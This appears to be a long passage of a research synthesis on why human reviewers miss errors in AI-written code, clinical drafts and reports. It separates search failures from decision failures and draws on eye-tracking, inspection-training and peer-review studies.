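If the decisive passage is on page 60 and scroll records show that the reviewer never went past page 12, the miss is a search failure. If page 60 did appear, the records show only that the passage was on the screen, not whether the reviewer looked at it. In the gorilla experiment, for example, the radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the five slices that contained the gorilla but looked at the gorilla itself for only a third of a second.

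Scrolling patterns may also indicate how well someone searched. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba, Shams and colleagues, 2020) examined how often radiologists scrolled through a scan, in addition to the usual analysis of their eye movements. An eye tracker gives only a position on the screen, so the scroll record is needed to show what was there at the time. Rubin's team therefore logged radiologists' scrolling along with their gaze, as AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns* reports. Anyone tracking gaze over a long document or a large code file would have to log scrolling too.

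Time per section can rule out a full reading. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a 600-word section has time to read only about 40 words at an ordinary speed, but those words could include the error. Short times are therefore good evidence of low coverage across many sections, and weaker evidence about whether the reviewer read a particular error they missed.

Test records can be more specific, because a test has a definite input and result. In the earlier example of code that ignored refunds, a log of the refund test shows that the reviewer had the minimum evidence in view, if the result appeared on their screen. A log that shows only a test with a cancelled charge doesn't prove a search failure, since the reviewer could have found the defect by reading the code. Raters would also need to know that the reviewer never opened the relevant file.

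Together, these records put limits on the number of search failures. Suppose that in 40 of the 96 misses in the worked example, the reviewer never opened the only source that could have revealed the error. In another 16, the reviewer opened the right passage and noted that it supported the claim. Between 40 and 80 of the misses were therefore search failures. The cued test's estimate of 70 falls within that range. An estimate of 25 would have shown that the test was flawed, perhaps because the cue made the errors harder to judge than in ordinary review.

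These limits hold only while the records reflect normal work. Reviewers who learn that their manager counts opened sources may start opening every source without reading any. The log would then show fewer search failures even though the reviewers missed as many errors as before. A team can guard against this by using the records to study the review process rather than to rate reviewers, and by checking that reviewers catch a larger share of planted errors when they open more sources.

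## What is known about where reviewers of AI outputs fail

Studies of people reviewing AI outputs usually record either where reviewers look or what they catch. None of the studies discussed here measures search failures and decision failures separately on the same reviewers. The coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest, but its logs can't show which lines of code participants read.

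### Where programmers look in AI-written code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people review it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 software organizations each reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label with the name of a fictional AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in gaze between labelled and unlabelled passages can't come from differences in the code.

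Participants looked longer at passages with the label. The increase was negligible for passages that were quick to review, but it was about 5 seconds on top of 15 for six lines with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a 25-line passage. The jumps between fixations stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that reviewers took more time but weren't more thorough.

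Jump length is a weak guide to S. Someone who reads ten lines closely and someone who reads all 25 closely can have the same average jump length. The extra time could mean that reviewers covered more of the passage, read it twice or thought longer about lines they had already read. The label also gave reviewers the prompt as evidence, and fourteen participants used it in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code. A reviewer who does this can catch code that runs properly but doesn't do what the prompt requested. Part of the extra time may have gone into that comparison, which people who saw the same passage without the label could not make.

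The researchers planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but they didn't score detection, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The study therefore shows how reviewers spend their time but doesn't estimate the hit rate or D.

The interviews suggest one way judgement could fail. Twelve of the 32 participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A trusting reviewer who is checking variable names could look at a logical fault and not recognise it, much as some developers missed the SQL injection flaw because they weren't thinking about security.

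Two earlier experiments used versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that are now years out of date, and their results conflict. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), students programmed a Minesweeper game, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner. The 15 students with usable gaze data looked at each word or symbol for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, compared with 696 milliseconds when working with a human partner and typing themselves, and 664 when the partner was typing.

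In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 participants, mostly students, Copilot code with real bugs and told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 didn't realize that an AI had written it. The informed half had longer total fixation times than the others (254 seconds per task, against 207) and fixed more of the bugs (58 percent, against 45).

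The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Al Madi's students were trying to build a game in limited time, and reading every suggestion closely would have slowed them down, whereas Tang's participants had instructions to check the code. A label that makes people careful during a review may do little for someone who accepts suggestions while writing code.

Of these three experiments, only Tang's scored performance, and a participant who found a bug but couldn't fix it got the same score as one who never saw it. The informed group used the editor's tools for tracing code more often, which suggests a wider search, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.078). They also spent less time on the task description (49 seconds, against 67), even though it contained some of the evidence that the code was wrong, such as the correct default values. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may therefore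 change where reviewers search as well as make them search more. Khojah and colleagues cite a similar result from 2020, in which reviewers who believed a patch was machine-made looked less at the code and more at its tests.

Changing how reviewers look at an output also doesn't always change their decision. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), labels showing a patch's urgency and its author's seniority affected how people looked at the code but not whether they accepted it.

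### What clinicians catch in AI drafts

Most of the available detection rates for AI-drafted documents come from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, a hit rate of roughly 25 to 35 percent.

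Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a higher rate. In 75 reviews, three clinicians checked AI-written medical summaries with the source at hand. Working unaided, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions.

Both figures are hit rates, so they don't show how many misses were search failures and how many were decision failures. Biro's figure also depends on how physicians responded to the errors they noticed, because a physician who noticed an error but corrected it inadequately was counted as having missed it. This may help explain why the figure is so low.

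*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, even though nothing in a draft points to an omission. The experiment had only four faulty drafts, so this comparison rests on very few errors of each kind.

Bedi and colleagues also ran reviews in which software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out. Clinicians in these reviews found 60.3 percent of the omissions themselves, and counting the highlighted omissions too raised the total to 79.0 percent. The highlights resemble the cues in a cued test, but neither figure estimates D, because the highlights didn't cover every omission and the higher total includes omissions that only the software found.

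Some apparent misses may be disagreements about what matters. In this study, an AI model decided which facts counted as omissions. Two clinicians also labeled omissions for comparison, and they didn't fully agree with the model or with each other. The overlap between the two clinicians' labels, measured by F1 (where 1 means identical labels), was 0.85 for one collection of documents and 0.72 for another. A clinician may therefore have noticed that a fact was missing and reasonably left it out.

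*RadMatch* (2026) shows how far reviewers' judgements of an error's significance can differ from what researchers intended. Four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports, some of which contained up to seven planted errors. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 percent of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant, often because an added finding was benign. If a reviewer in ordinary work passed one of these statements, knowing it was false but thinking it harmless, a rater might record a decision failure. Test teams therefore need to agree with their reviewers beforehand on which errors to report.

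The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, so they weren't flagging indiscriminately. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2, which means they missed at least 16 percent even if every entry matched a different planted error. These specialists' only task was to list errors, so people who review reports as one duty among many may well miss more.

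The most encouraging result comes from a very small sample. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. An audit found one fabrication in the drafts, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

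Only six physicians reviewed the one error, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36 percent to almost 100 percent. They had also written a note for the same patient earlier, so they might have recognized the fabrication from memory without rechecking the record, which a physician who hadn't written a note couldn't do in normal use. It is unclear whether the physician who missed the error skipped the line or read it and believed it.

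The audit also found six omissions. In 21 of 36 instances, the physicians had left the same items out of their handwritten notes, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the items weren't critical. They don't report how often the physicians restored those items when editing the drafts, so the audit gives no detection rate for omissions.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). Some edits therefore probably removed or altered correct material. Counting only the errors that reviewers remove would not show this.

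### Errors in drafts that clinicians used

Records from live work avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but they are harder to interpret. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft in the 1,438 that they discarded.

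This doesn't establish that clinicians recognize bad drafts and reject them. They discarded 92 percent of all the drafts, and the checker found errors in only 307, so at least 1,131 discarded drafts had no error that the checker detected. Clinicians must often have had another reason to write their own reply, such as the draft's tone or length. An error in a draft they used isn't necessarily a miss either, because the clinician may have corrected it before sending the reply.

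Chen and colleagues also found that some subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of errors in used drafts. They had expected this kind of error to get past reviewers. But the largest increase was only 1.1 percentage points, and the used drafts contained just 36 errors, so the pattern may depend on one or two cases. The checker was also unreliable, as its detailed error labels fully matched a physician's in only half of a 100-message sample.

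### Automation bias at each stage

Researchers often attribute missed AI errors to automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) defines it to include both reduced scrutiny and acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The two-stage model treats these as separate effects. A reviewer who trusts the system may search less, which lowers S, or may search just as much but demand stronger evidence before objecting, which lowers D. Lijo's AI reviewer showed the first effect when it checked fewer figures after he understated the drafting system's error rate.

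*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The ratings alone don't establish whether a wrong suggestion made radiologists look less carefully or made them doubt what they saw.

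A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. One possible reason is that the AI tended to fail on cases pathologists would also have misjudged without it. The mammogram experiment used suggestions that researchers had deliberately made wrong, so many probably concerned cases radiologists could otherwise have rated correctly. In both studies, clinicians read images with AI advice, which is a different task from checking a finished document.

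The table shows how each form of automation bias would affect a reviewer who normally has an S of 0.80, a D of 0.80 and an F of 0.10. Both forms reduce the hit rate from 64 to 48 percent.

| | Normal review | Searches less | Demands more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| Hit rate | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| Correct passages reported | 8% | 6% | 2.5% |
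| d′ calculated from the totals | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| c calculated from the totals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

False alarms help distinguish search failures from decision failures. Hits fall by a quarter in both cases, but false alarms fall by a quarter when the reviewer searches less and by more than two-thirds when the reviewer demands more evidence. A third possibility is that the AI's fluent explanation makes wrong claims look right. Hits may then fall while false alarms stay the same, which would indicate lower sensitivity.

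To find out which effect is at work, a team could give two randomly chosen groups the same documents with the same planted errors, tell only one group that an AI wrote the documents, and compare hits, false alarms and the sources each group opened. A cued test would be a further check, since D should stay at 0.80 if the reviewers only search less and fall to 0.60 if they demand more evidence. The AI label has to appear in the cued test too, or the reviewers may go back to their usual criterion.

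Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain what makes human oversight effective. Their two main quantities are sensitivity and response bias, which they define as the tendency to report errors given a certain amount of perceived evidence. Response bias therefore corresponds to the criterion. The account fits a reviewer who has examined an output and must decide whether to object, but it does not explicitly separate search from detection. A reviewer who never reached an error is treated as having failed to detect it.

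In the last two rows of the table, the reviewer who searches less judges as well as before and uses the same criterion, but the totals suggest lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. A manager relying on these totals might provide training in judgement or encourage the reviewer to speak up, when the reviewer needed to open more sources.

Langer and colleagues also extend their account to unfair outputs, and point out that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. The disagreements among clinicians suggest that researchers also need a standard for which factual errors are important enough to report.

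### What people say about their own checking

Comparing false alarms works only if reviewers examine correct and faulty passages about equally often, but some people decide what to check by how suspicious it looks. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 890 gave a usable answer to an open-ended question about whether, why and how they checked AI results.

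| Reported habit | Share of usable answers |
|---|---|
| Check at least sometimes | 75% |
| Always check | 13% |
| Check rarely or never | 24% |
| Check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 11% |
| Compare the result with other sources | 25% |

The categories overlap, and people answered in their own words, so someone who didn't mention other sources may still use them. The survey also didn't measure anyone's accuracy. Even if the 75 percent figure is right, it doesn't provide an estimate of S, because a person who checks "sometimes" might verify most claims or very few.

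Reviewers who check only what looks suspicious rely on an initial judgement to decide where to search. Suppose an AI answer gives the wrong date for a treaty. A reader would recognize the mistake if they looked the treaty up in an encyclopedia, but they don't because the date seems plausible. This is a search failure, but more time wouldn't prevent it unless the reader also changed how they choose what to check. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern about errors that are hard to spot.

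People's descriptions of their own reviewing can also be misleading. Many of the programmers in the study by Khojah and colleagues said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements did not reflect this.

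## Training for search and training for judgement

Training for judgement gives reviewers practice on examples until they can recognize an error and tell whether it is serious enough to report, while training for search teaches them where to look and in what order. The evidence for training judgement is considerably stronger. All the training studies described here used bags, lenses, aircraft, X-rays or research papers written by people, so they provide only indirect evidence about reviewing AI outputs.

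### What practice improves

McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004) whether practice makes people look in better places or recognize more of what they look at. Sixteen young adults searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each completed five sessions of 300 images, one in five of which contained a knife, and got feedback after every answer. The first four sessions used the same set of four knives, and the fifth used a different set.

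| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives reported | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Knives looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Knives reported after a look | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Knives reported without a recorded look | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Average time to pass a harmless bag | 3.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Nearly all the improvement came from recognition. By these figures, the knives people looked at and still missed fell from about 16 in every 100 to 7, while those they missed without a recorded look fell only from 14 to 13. False alarms didn't rise, so people hadn't simply lowered their criterion for reporting a knife.

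Practice did make people search faster. They needed fewer eye movements to reach the knife, and they passed harmless bags in about half the time. They seem to have used their new skill to finish sooner instead of covering more of the bag. McCarley and colleagues conclude that training should concentrate on recognition rather than scanning. But nobody taught these people how to scan, so the experiment shows only that practice alone doesn't widen coverage. The researchers base their advice against teaching scanning on earlier work in which scanning strategies proved hard to teach.

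Working airport screeners gave a slightly different result. Koller and colleagues compared 98 screeners who had trained on a computer program for six months to 95 who hadn't. The program began with threats in easy views, then rotated them and hid them behind other objects. It used new combinations of threats and bags each time so that screeners couldn't memorize the images. The trained group reported more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

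The researchers then used the search-time formula to split each screener's response times into search time and non-search time, which covers recognizing, deciding and responding. The trained group had shorter non-search times for all four kinds of threat, but shorter search times only for homemade bombs and a mixed category that included gas sprays and tasers. Search times were no shorter for guns and knives, which experienced screeners presumably already knew well. The overall effect was also much larger on non-search time (0.31) than on search time (0.04), on a scale from 0 to 1.

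Screeners who learn what a bomb looks like in an X-ray may therefore notice its parts sooner, so training in judgement can also help with search. Ghylin and colleagues had found the same for bombs. After an average of 88 training sessions of 20 minutes each, or about 29 hours, their trained screeners took an average of 5.7 seconds to report a bomb, compared with 9.1 seconds for untrained screeners. Both parts of that time were shorter.

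In the study by Koller and colleagues, trained screeners found threats faster than the others but spent about as long on harmless bags. The researchers take this as a sign of more thorough search, which faster detection alone would not show. Neither study describes assigning screeners to training at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Koller's trained group also took the test in the program they had trained on.

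The gain was smaller in a study of radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data*, tested eight of them before and after a six-month course in reading chest X-rays. The share of lung nodules they missed fell from 47 to 42 percent. Eight radiologists missed 41 percent, so the course seems to have brought the radiographers almost level with them. But eight novices missed only 45 percent, fewer than the radiographers before the course, which suggests results from groups this small are noisy. In every group, most misses were decision failures rather than search failures.

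### Teaching the standard as well as the defect

Reviewers may recognize a flaw without knowing whether it matters. Rebsamen, Boucheix and Fayol (2010), in *Quality control in the optical industry*, studied this problem at an eyeglass-lens factory, where inspectors had about five seconds to find flaws that were mostly a fraction of a millimeter wide. Whether a lens was acceptable depended on the type, severity, position and number of its flaws.

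Eighteen inspectors each examined the same 50 lenses twice, a week apart. When asked only whether each lens had a flaw, they overlooked 11 percent of the flaws that were just bad enough to reject. When asked whether each lens was acceptable, they passed 37 percent of the lenses with those flaws. Most of these wrong passes were therefore decision failures.

Nine supervisors with more than 15 years' experience passed 43 percent of the borderline bad lenses, while nine inspectors with less than a year's experience passed 31 percent. The supervisors also rejected fewer acceptable lenses, so they may have used a stricter criterion for rejection. A team that follows the example of its most senior people could adopt that criterion without anyone having chosen it.

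The factory had taught new inspectors how to hold and clean a lens, but given them no real practice in judging how severe a flaw was. Rebsamen and colleagues designed separate exercises for recognizing flaws and for grading them. In the first exercise, 30 recruits studied two typical examples of each of five kinds of flaw, then identified a mix of typical and unusual flaws. They got more than 85 percent right within a 45-minute session. Recruits who got feedback after every answer did better than those who got it after each block of answers, but only in the first block.

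Another 30 recruits learned to sort flaws into four grades of severity. Half compared each flaw with a printed scale, while the others studied the scale once and then judged from memory. On new lenses, the memory group averaged 70 percent correct and the scale group 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The memory group was clearly ahead immediately after training, but not 48 hours later. Comparison samples worked about as well as memorized standards. For someone reviewing AI-written clinical notes, the samples might include a note that omits an allergy and one that omits a remark about the weather.

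The researchers then combined the exercises in a 12-month program for 15 employees, who alternated between training and production. Trainees worked through ten series of 28 lenses with immediate feedback, repeating a series until they got more than 90 percent right. At first the flaws were marked, but later the trainees had to find them unaided.

Four times during the program, trainees inspected new lenses without feedback and said whether each one had a flaw and whether it was acceptable. By the fourth test, they recognized good lenses as well as experts did, but they still found fewer flaws and rejected fewer bad lenses. After 12 months, their error rate on the production line was 2.19 percent, compared with 1.69 percent for experts. The study had no untrained group, so some of this progress may have come from a year of ordinary work.

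A team could copy the two-question test to see which skill is weaker. The first question isn't a pure measure of search, though, because an inspector can look straight at a flaw and mistake it for dust.

### Teaching people where to look

Researchers in aircraft inspection have tried to teach search directly. Gramopadhye, Drury and Sharit (1997), in *Feedback strategies for visual search in airframe structural inspection*, note that training usually tells inspectors how well they performed. They examined feedback on search strategy as an alternative, and report that feedback in general has consistently helped inspectors when it was timely and appropriate. *Evaluating Different Display Techniques for Communicating Search Strategy Training* compared three ways of showing novices, in real time, where an expert looked while inspecting a virtual aircraft. It describes search strategy training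 as an effective way to improve inspection.

This seems to conflict with the advice from McCarley and colleagues to leave scanning alone, but the difference may lie in what people were searching. Aircraft of one type share a structure, and experts know where cracks tend to form, so a novice can reuse an expert's route on the next aircraft. In the baggage experiment, the researchers put the knives in random places among random objects, and they suggest this left people with few patterns to learn.

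An AI-written report falls somewhere between the two. An error could be in any paragraph, but the evidence that would reveal it is often in a predictable place. A trainee could watch an experienced reviewer check each revenue figure, including its year and units, against the company's filing. The trainee would learn which sources to open and in what order, and wouldn't need to copy the reviewer's eye movements.

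Copying an expert could also teach bad habits. Wu and Wolfe note that people tend to look at less of an image as they become expert, because they learn which parts don't need attention. A trainee who copies the expert's shorter search without that knowledge may skip a section that the expert would have checked in a different report. Experts would need to explain what they skip and why.

### Feedback on where people have looked

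People remember poorly where they have looked. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) tested whether showing them would help them find what they missed. Across six experiments, 109 people searched photographs or artificial textures for a faint colored shape. In three experiments, they could press a key to see which regions they had or hadn't looked at. In the fourth, a gray cover over each region faded as they looked at it. In the last two, they answered first, then saw the ten of 24 regions they had looked at the least, and could change their answer.

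Accuracy improved reliably in only one experiment, the first of the two with a reminder after the answer. The improvement disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated that experiment with a target in half of the images instead of a quarter, and they think the first result was probably a false positive. The reminder had highlighted the target's location in only about 8 percent of the images that contained a target, and people did no better on those images than on the rest. So people had usually given the target's region more attention than the regions the reminder highlighted, which left few search failures to correct.

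Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, recruited 369 students and got mixed results. Some looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded drawings, and others for a T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a target.

| Search | Feedback | Hit rate without feedback | Hit rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo | Gray cover clears where the person looks | 65% | 76% |
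| Waldo | Gray cover appears after the person looks away | 66% | 53% |
| Waldo | Gray cover clears automatically, section by section | 71% | 59% |
| T among Ls | Gray cover appears after the person looks away | 35% | 32% |
| T among Ls | Gray cover clears where the person looks | 35% | 37% |

The feedback in the second row did harm, probably because it discouraged people from looking again. Each section of a drawing contained many figures, so a student could look at one, move on and see the section turn gray without having examined Waldo. Return looks fell from 30 to 13 percent, and students gave up on drawings without Waldo after 19 seconds instead of 30. A log that marks a 90-page filing as "checked" once a reviewer opens it could have the same effect. Feedback didn't help in the letter searches either, where each section held one item, so crowded sections don't fully explain the results.

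Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski got a better result in 1990 with a different kind of feedback. According to Wu and Wolfe, radiologists performed better after being shown places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything.

One likely reason is that this feedback targets decision failures. These are common in reading chest X-rays, and a map of unvisited areas can't correct them. Drew and Williams acknowledge this limit and suggest that coverage feedback might work better where most misses are search failures.

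Feedback on where readers looked longest also reveals more about the target than feedback on regions they never looked at. An unviewed region may well be empty, but a long look suggests that something there caught the reader's attention. Manning and colleagues found that whenever people looked at a spot for more than three seconds without reporting it, they had missed a target, so feedback on such spots would have sent them back only to real misses. The participants and images also differed between the studies, so a fair test would give both kinds of feedback to similar people on the same images.

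Long looks are less informative in text, where a sentence may just be hard to read. A closer equivalent might be opening a claim's source twice and then passing the claim without comment. Asking the reviewer to reconsider that claim would return them to something they may have doubted, whereas a list of every claim whose source they had not opened would be longer and most of the claims on it would be correct.

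Gaze records can also support advice about when to stop searching. In *Attention allocation aid for visual search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) built a system that estimates how likely a person is to have found any target by now, then recommends moving on or continuing. It helped people in a simulated surveillance task. Unlike a coverage map, it doesn't leave people to work out for themselves whether they have seen enough.

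### Training people who review text

The closest evidence on reviewing AI-written reports comes from peer review, in which researchers check a paper before a journal publishes it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. During the study, the reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods.

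Before training, peer reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, a hit rate of 29 percent. Across all groups, the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors (36 percent) and untrained reviewers 2.7 (30 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 0.9 errors, and Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as low. According to a summary on a site run by ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

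The training probably didn't work by making people search for longer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, found no effect of training on review time, which averaged 117 minutes with training and 109 without. Reviewers may have become better at recognizing errors, or they may have lowered their criterion for calling something an error. According to the ASAPbio summary, trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, but either change could explain that. Counting how often reviewers criticized sound methods would help to separate the two explanations.

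The hit rates may also understate what reviewers noticed, since those who already had grounds for rejecting a paper may not have listed every error. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors. For example, more than 60 percent of them reported that the trial assigned patients in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers.

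These results don't rule out larger gains from sustained practice. The *BMJ* training was short, whereas the lens inspectors trained for a year and got an immediate answer on each practice lens. Feedback can also be too general to learn from. In one trial in the meta-analysis, reviewers received the editor's rating of their review. Reviewers who get a low rating learn that they did badly, but they may not learn which error they missed or what evidence would have revealed it. In the meta-analysis, training, mentoring and feedback of this kind had no overall effect on review quality.

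Sending people a list of things to check may achieve even less. Cochrane describes two trials in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to use reporting checklists, which set out what a paper should disclose. The reminders had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported those items. This measures reviewers' work only indirectly, since an author may not add a missing detail that a reviewer requests. Still, the trials give no evidence that sending reviewers a list of common AI errors would be enough without practice.

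### Training for errors that change with each model

A new model may make different errors from the one reviewers trained on. In the baggage experiment, practice made people 12 percentage points more likely to recognise a knife they had looked at, and switching to new knives reduced that gain by four points. McCarley and colleagues warn that the loss could be greater in real screening, because their targets were all knives and people knew the change was coming.

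A change of model can also change where reviewers need to look for evidence. Suppose reviewers learn to catch invented references by looking each one up in an index. The next model cites only real papers but sometimes credits them with findings they don't contain. Every reference now passes the index check, so a reviewer who stops there misses these errors. This is a search failure, because the evidence is in papers the reviewer never opens, and more practice with the index wouldn't prevent it.

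Airport screeners face a similar problem with the mixed category of "other" threats. Koller and colleagues explain that the list changes so often that screeners never get as used to these objects as to guns and knives. Training still shortened both search and non-search time for this category, so practice can be worthwhile even when the targets keep changing, provided the practice continues.

For AI outputs, this means collecting new examples whenever the model changes. Someone would need to check a sample of the new model's outputs against their sources and build exercises from the errors they find. McCarley and colleagues recommend making training targets as varied as possible, so the exercises should include several versions of each kind of error. The exercises should also include plenty of correct passages, as a cued test should.

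Each answer should get immediate feedback that shows the evidence. For a misattributed finding, the feedback should show the passage in the cited paper beside the claim. The *BMJ* results faded, which suggests repeating the exercises within six months even if the model stays the same.

Teams could also teach search routines that don't depend on what an error looks like, such as tracing every figure to its original source. Such a routine would catch both the invented reference and the misattributed finding, so it should stay useful longer than a list of examples of either error. But it takes longer to carry out, and reviewers with a tight deadline may abandon it.

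To test whether training carries over, a team can leave some kinds of error out of the exercises and plant them in the test. It should compare trained reviewers with a randomly chosen group who haven't trained yet, using both ordinary review and a cued test. If the trained group does better only on the kinds of error it practised, the team will need new exercises for the next model. If it does better in the cued test but not in ordinary review, the reviewers can recognize the errors but still aren't finding them.

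The likely gain from training judgement depends on how well reviewers already search. In the baggage experiment, practice roughly halved the share of knives that people looked at but missed. If training did the same for the reviewers in the earlier worked example, whose S is 0.65, D would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and the hit rate from 52 to about 59 percent. Tom reaches 90 percent of errors but recognizes only 60 percent of those. Halving the share of errors he reaches but fails to recognize would raise his D to 0.80 and his hit rate from 54 to 72 percent.

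## Pacing, error rates and when reviewers stop

Even for trained reviewers, a deadline or quota often determines how long they keep looking. Otherwise they decide for themselves, usually without a rule. These limits and the reviewers' own choices mainly affect how much they search.

### Deadlines, quotas and self-pacing

Drury brought together seven studies of factory inspectors in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) and found that accuracy depended on speed in a similar way whatever the product. He used this relationship to calculate the most economical speed. Two later papers calculate it using explicit search models. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balances the cost of time against the cost of errors for an inspector who searches at random, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search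 strategy* does the same for an inspector who searches in order.

*The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* points out that some changes to a job improve both quality and throughput, and attributes the apparent conflict with the trade-off to different kinds of intervention. A shorter deadline moves a reviewer to an earlier point on the same curve of accuracy against time. Putting each source passage beside its claim would make the curve steeper, so the reviewer could finish sooner and still catch more errors.

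Who controls the pace also seems to matter. In *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, Schlegel and Beneke (1986) asked 12 students to find flaws in a cross made of printed characters. Six saw each display for a fixed time, and six moved on when they were ready. The table gives the share of displays they judged correctly.

| | One kind of flaw | Three kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, half a second | 88% | 83% |
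| Fixed, one second | 95% | 86% |
| Self-paced, told to be quick | 96% | 90% |
| Self-paced, told to be accurate | 96% | 94% |

The self-paced students took 1.1 seconds on average, only slightly longer than the students given one second. With six people in each group, the difference between those two groups (94 against 90 percent overall) could easily be chance. Schlegel and Beneke also describe a better test from 1982, in which Eskew and Riche had two people inspect the same items at once while only one controlled the pace. Both had equal time, but the one in control did better. Control probably helps because people can spend longer on the items they find difficult.

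This should matter more for AI outputs, where one claim can take ten seconds to check and the next three minutes. A deadline for a whole batch lets reviewers spend more time on the claims that need it. In another experiment that Schlegel and Beneke describe, self-paced inspectors of printed circuits found more defects than machine-paced inspectors, although both groups had about 52 minutes for 255 slides.

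A reviewer working to a quota can also divide the time badly. Suppose two similar reports must be finished in ten minutes and a random search takes five minutes on average to reach an error. Spending five minutes on each gives an S of 0.63 for both. Spending eight minutes on one and two on the other gives 0.80 and 0.33, an average of 0.56. Giving one report more time than the other is worthwhile only if it is longer, riskier or harder to check.

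### Time on task and breaks

See and colleagues recommend at most two hours of continuous visual inspection and report that long shifts reduce its quality. They don't estimate how far detection falls after two hours or how much of it a break restores. Two hours is a reasonable ceiling for a review schedule, but the limit comes from people inspecting physical parts. Someone checking an AI-written report reads, opens sources and writes comments. That variety might make the work less tiring, or having more to keep in mind might make it more tiring.

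See and colleagues also warn that automation can worsen lapses of attention, because an inspector who only monitors a machine is no longer actively searching. A reviewer who approves one correct draft after another may be in a similar position.

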